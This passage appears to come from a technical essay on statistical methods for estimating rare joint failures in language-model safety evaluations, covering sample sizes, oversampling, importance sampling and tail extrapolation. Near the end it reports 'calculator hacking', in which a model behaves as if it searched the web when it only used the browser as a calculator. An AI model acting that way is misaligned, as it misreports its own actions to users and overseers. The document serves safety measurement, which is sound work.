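If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 0.1% for 3,000 transcripts. The table has 0.12% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% of error at each end.

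A count of zero in a small test is only weak evidence that joint failures are rare. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model missed, but with 130 questions the upper limit on the joint failure rate is still 3%.

An evaluator looking for failures she has not defined in advance needs more than three expected occurrences. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI regenerates responses to past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before releasing it. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for ten such kinds. Under these assumptions, each kind needs about 20 expected occurrences, so a sample of 700,000 responses could rule out only new misbehaviours that occur in more than 0.003% of responses.

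These limits assume independent transcripts and perfect judges. If the 3,000 transcripts are ten responses to each of 300 prompts, the bound could be as weak as 1%. If two judges each independently catch 90% of failures, they catch both failures in 81% of joint cases, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.12%. False alarms can distort the estimate more. A harm judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will turn 1% of the honesty failures into apparent joint failures. If honesty fails in 5% of transcripts, that adds 0.05 percentage points to the measured joint failure rate, half of the original 0.1% bound.

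### A sample-size calculation

Suppose each of two attributes fails in 5% of transcripts, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.25%. An evaluator wants to know how many transcripts she needs to detect a true joint rate of 0.5%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

1. Under independence, the observed joint rate has a standard error of √(0.0025 × 0.9975/n) = 0.0499/√n.
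2. To keep false alarms at 5%, she rejects independence when the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.0025, which puts the cut-off at 0.0025 + 0.0821/√n.
3. If the true rate is 0.005, the standard error is 0.0705/√n. For 80% power, the cut-off must lie 0.842 standard errors below 0.005, at 0.005 − 0.0594/√n.
4. Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.0025 = 0.1415/√n, so n is about 3,200.

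At that size she expects 8 joint failures under independence and 16 at the higher rate. The normal approximation slightly overstates the power for counts this small. An exact test needs at least 14 joint failures to reject independence. Its power is 73% with 3,200 transcripts and reaches 80% with about 3,400.

If two attributes each fail at a small rate p, detecting a doubling of their joint failure rate takes about 8/p² transcripts, so halving both rates roughly quadruples the number needed.

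| Failure rate of each attribute | Joint rate if independent | Transcripts needed to detect twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 790 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.0025% | 320,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 8 million |

Strong dependence is much easier to detect. With 5% failure rates and a latent correlation of 0.5, the joint rate is 1.22%, and about 450 transcripts are enough to detect the dependence. Detecting a joint rate only one and a half times the rate under independence takes about 11,400 transcripts.

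Released models often have failure rates near the bottom of the table or below it. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 responses and harassment in 63. If the two were independent, 700,000 responses would contain an average of only 0.17 with both, and detecting a doubling of that joint rate would take about 32 million responses. But two joint cases in 700,000 responses would be strong evidence against independence, since two or more would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Hateful content is probably also harassing far more often than chance would predict, so a test of this pair would not need 32 million responses.

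### Choosing a threshold

Donnelly and Embrechts drew samples from a Gaussian and a Gumbel copula. Both variables exceeded 2 in 43 Gaussian points and 70 Gumbel points, and both exceeded 3 in 1 Gaussian point and 5 Gumbel points. If the two copulas produced joint extremes equally often, each such point would be equally likely to come from either sample. A split at least as uneven as 43 to 70 would then occur 1.4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 1 to 5 would occur 22% of the time. The higher threshold therefore gives weaker evidence that the copulas differ, even though the ratio between the counts is larger. To detect the true difference with 80% power in a two-sided test, an analyst would need about 4,500 points per sample at a threshold of 2 and about 25,000 at a threshold of 3.

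A looser threshold also has a drawback, because it counts milder failures, whose dependence may differ from that of severe ones. Analysts who model extreme losses face the same choice. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, published in 2026, notes that a low threshold leaves more observations to fit, but the standard formula for the tail may not yet hold at that threshold.

An evaluator with n transcripts can use the sample-size formula to choose a starting threshold. The strictest level at which she could detect a doubling is about u = √(8/n), which for 10,000 transcripts is the worst 2.8% of scores on each attribute. She can fix that threshold before seeing any scores, along with a stricter one that marks real danger. She should still report the count and its exact interval at the stricter threshold, though they probably won't show whether two models differ.

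### Oversampling difficult prompts

An evaluator can collect more joint failures by running more of the prompts that tend to cause them. She then weights the results by how common such prompts are in real use. Suppose hard prompts make up 1% of real traffic. She runs 1,500 hard prompts and 1,500 easy ones, and finds 150 joint failures on the hard prompts and none on the easy ones. The estimated joint failure rate in real traffic is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.10%.

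An ordinary sample of 3,000 would contain about three joint failures, giving an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. With oversampling, the hard prompts contribute between 0.085% and 0.116%. But by the rule of three, the easy prompts could contribute up to 0.2%, so the total could be as high as 0.3%. Oversampling has greatly raised the lower limit but has not lowered the upper one, which matters more for safety. To lower the upper limit, she has to assume that easy prompts hardly ever cause joint failures, or test many more of them.

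Importance sampling applies the same idea to the responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common. They sampled k responses xᵢ from this unsafe version and estimated the original model's failure probability as

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the response under the original and the unsafe version. For joint failures, h would be 1 only if the response fails on both attributes. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

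The estimate is correct on average only if the unsafe version can produce every failure that the original can, and in practice it must not produce any of them too rarely. Suppose one kind of failure has probability 1 in 10,000 under the original model but 1 in a million under the unsafe version. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it. If it appears once, its weight of 100 puts the estimate at 20%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also from 2026, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage could easily affect joint failures, since a model steered toward harmful answers may give them openly and seldom hide them behind a lie.

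Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

Another approach reaches rare failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start from random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as severe. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst thousandth (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). To apply this method to joint failures, an evaluator could define severity as the smaller of the two attributes' severity ranks, which is high only when both ranks are high. The resulting probability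 applies only to the distribution of starting prompts. Eshra and colleagues build theirs artificially and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Bounding a joint rate by its pairs

Failures on three attributes together are rarer than failures on any two of them, so the pairs supply more data. If t is the rate at which attributes 1, 2 and 3 all fail, p₁ is the failure rate of attribute 1, and p₁₂, p₁₃ and p₂₃ are the pairwise rates, then

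p₁₂ + p₁₃ − p₁ ≤ t ≤ min(p₁₂, p₁₃, p₂₃).

The lower bound holds because the joint failures of both pairs on the left are also failures of attribute 1, so they must overlap if their rates add up to more than p₁. When each attribute fails in 10% of transcripts and each pair fails together in 8%, t lies between 6% and 8%. At pairwise rates of 2%, as in the earlier three-component example, the lower bound is negative and doesn't constrain t.

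The bounds assume nothing about the form of the dependence. They also apply when no transcript was scored on all three attributes, provided the pairs come from the same model and the same mix of prompts. An evaluator who uses the pair with the fewest joint failures should correct for having compared three pairs. If that pair has no joint failures in 3,000 transcripts, the correction raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.14%.

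In large groups, the upper bound can be far above the true rate of complete failure. In the earlier example of ten components with pairwise rates of 2%, the true rate was 1.22% with a common shock and 0.006% with a Gaussian copula. The bound is 2% in both cases, so it is a cautious figure for a safety argument but a poor forecast.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test, and the evaluator has to extrapolate. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the starting point is each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. It can be above zero even if no response in the test showed the behaviour. The method has four steps:

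1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

A straight line on this scale means that the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the top prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the top prompt in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves at each step, so the method forecasts 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top prompt in 100,000. An evaluator can apply the method to joint failures without choosing a copula by letting p be the probability that a response fails on both attributes.

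Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. They did not test changes in the kind of prompt between evaluation and deployment, and they gave no uncertainty estimates for the forecasts.

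Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. Those factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst, and they are based on only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. Forecasts for several other scores, such as response length, tended to be too high, so a developer cannot fix the method by adding a standard margin.

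Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes the tail stays straight out to the deployment size and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in deployment. Using more than ten scores makes the fitted line less noisy but biases it if the tail is curved. No choice of scores helps if the test omits a whole kind of prompt.

The same two assumptions matter when an evaluator extrapolates a joint failure rate to stricter thresholds. In the simplest version, she measures the rate with thresholds at the worst 5% and the worst 0.5% of scores, then assumes that tightening them another tenfold, to the worst 0.05%, will divide the rate by the same factor. The table gives joint failures per million transcripts, with exact values at the first two levels.

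| True dependence | Worst 5% | Worst 0.5% | Forecast for worst 0.05% | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 12,200 | 495 | 20 | 21 |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 16,950 | 1,385 | 113 | 130 |
| Independent, except for a fault in 1 conversation per 100,000 | 2,509 | 35 | 0.5 | 10 |

The forecast does well for both smooth copulas, although their tail dependence coefficients differ. It is 21 times too low for the fault, which gives a conversation the worst possible scores on both attributes. With real data the error would probably be larger, since a sample of 20,000 transcripts has an 82% chance of containing no faulty conversation.

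### Repeating the credit modellers' error

An evaluator who fits a curve to ordinary transcripts and forecasts a failure rate of one in a million is extrapolating from common failures to rare ones. This looks like what credit analysts did before 2008, when they applied assumptions from years of rising house prices to securities exposed to a nationwide fall in those prices.

Evaluators can vary their assumptions by comparing copula families and changing the number of scores in the fit, then publish the full range of results. This works well for uncertainty about the shape of the tail. It does not help when a kind of failure is missing from the data, because every curve is fitted to the same data. Credit analysts could have fitted several copulas to data from the good years, but none would have accounted for the fall in house prices, which was not in that data.

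If n transcripts contain no sign of a shared fault, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at about 3/n. For 20,000 transcripts, that is 150 per million. A forecast of 20 joint failures per million from those transcripts may be the best guess, but the data alone cannot rule out a rate several times higher. An evaluator who publishes a forecast below 3/n should state that it assumes no such fault exists.

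Developers have an advantage over the credit analysts because they can check forecasts within weeks of release. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the production data. Most were within a factor of about five. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production environment closely enough. This is the rate of a single failure, so even a marginal can be wrong by a factor of 21. If two independent failures were each underestimated by that much, the forecast of their joint rate would be too low by a factor of 441.

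### What a report of joint failure should contain

A reader should be able to recompute the joint rate, judge how far it could be off, and tell measured figures from extrapolated ones. The counts for all four combinations provide most of the information needed, since the separate rates, the odds ratio and the exact interval can be calculated from them. Joint failures are usually few enough for people to read every one. They should also read some transcripts with only one recorded failure, to see how often the judges missed the other. The right-hand column gives an invented example for one pair of attributes.

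| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | 3,200 prompts drawn at random from one month of traffic, one response each |
| Definition of failure, and when the evaluator fixed it | A score of 7 or worse out of 10, fixed before scoring |
| Pairs tested | 3, chosen in advance |
| Judges | A different model for each attribute |
| Human check | Readers confirmed 14 of the 16 joint failures, and found 1 missed joint failure in 100 transcripts with a single failure |
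| Counts | Both fail 16, only honesty 144, only harm avoidance 144, neither 2,896 |
| Joint rate with exact 95% interval | 0.50% (0.29% to 0.81%) |
| Comparison with independence | 8 expected, odds ratio 2.2 |
| Smallest joint rate the test could reliably detect | About 0.5%, twice the independent rate |
| Severe failures (a score of 10 on both) | None in 3,200, so below 0.094% with 95% confidence |
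| Forecast for severe failures, with its assumptions | 0.01%, assuming a Gaussian copula with latent correlation 0.19, a score of 10 in 0.5% of transcripts on each attribute, and no unseen common fault |
| Check after release | The same judges and thresholds on 100,000 conversations from the first month |
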